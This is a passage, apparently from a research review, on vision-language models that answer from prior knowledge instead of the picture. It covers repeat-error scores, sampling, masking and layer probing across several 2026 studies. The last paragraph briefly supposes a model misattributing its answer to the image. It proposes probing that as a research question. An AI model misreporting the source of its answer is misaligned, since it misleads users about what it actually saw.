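The same problem occurs with ordinary objects, as in the earlier example of the blue banana that a model calls yellow. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures it by asking each question with and without the picture. The score is the percentage of a model's wrong answers without the picture that it repeats when shown the picture. A model that gets 100 questions wrong without the pictures and repeats 40 of those answers with them scores 40%.

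A repeated answer doesn't show where the model failed, however. The model may have encoded the blue but not used it, or it may have failed to encode the colour and relied on its guess. The same ambiguity affects *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026), in which many errors on altered pictures matched prior knowledge. Showing the original next to the altered picture often helped when the difference was easy to spot, such as a change in the number of objects, but some models improved little or relied even more on prior knowledge.

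*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) argues that perception isn't the bottleneck, because correct answers appear when a model tries again. Sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by 15 to 22 points. But repeated guessing has the same effect. A model that saw nothing and guessed correctly 20% of the time would give at least one right answer in eight with a probability of:

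1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

Changing which parts of the picture a model uses is more informative. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that worked examples made models attend less to parts of a picture that suggest the usual answer and more to parts that show the actual one. Masking the image tokens that carried the misleading cues also reduced errors. Masking adds no information, so where it fixed an error, the remaining image tokens must already have contained enough evidence for the correct answer.

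*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) is a reason not to extend this to every error. It found correct answers in the middle layers of three models that had answered wrongly, but patching whole layers gave no evidence that these representations affected the output. The only evidence of an effect came from a single attention head in InternVL3.

None of these studies of prior knowledge includes a question about where the model's answer came from. Researchers could ask the model what colour the blue banana is, and then whether it got that colour from the picture or from general knowledge. If it answered "Yellow, because bananas usually are", it would have the colour wrong but the source right. If it answered "Yellow, as the picture shows", it would be wrong about the source too, provided the colour came from prior knowledge. But if the encoder had made the banana look yellow, the same answer would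 be an ordinary error of perception.
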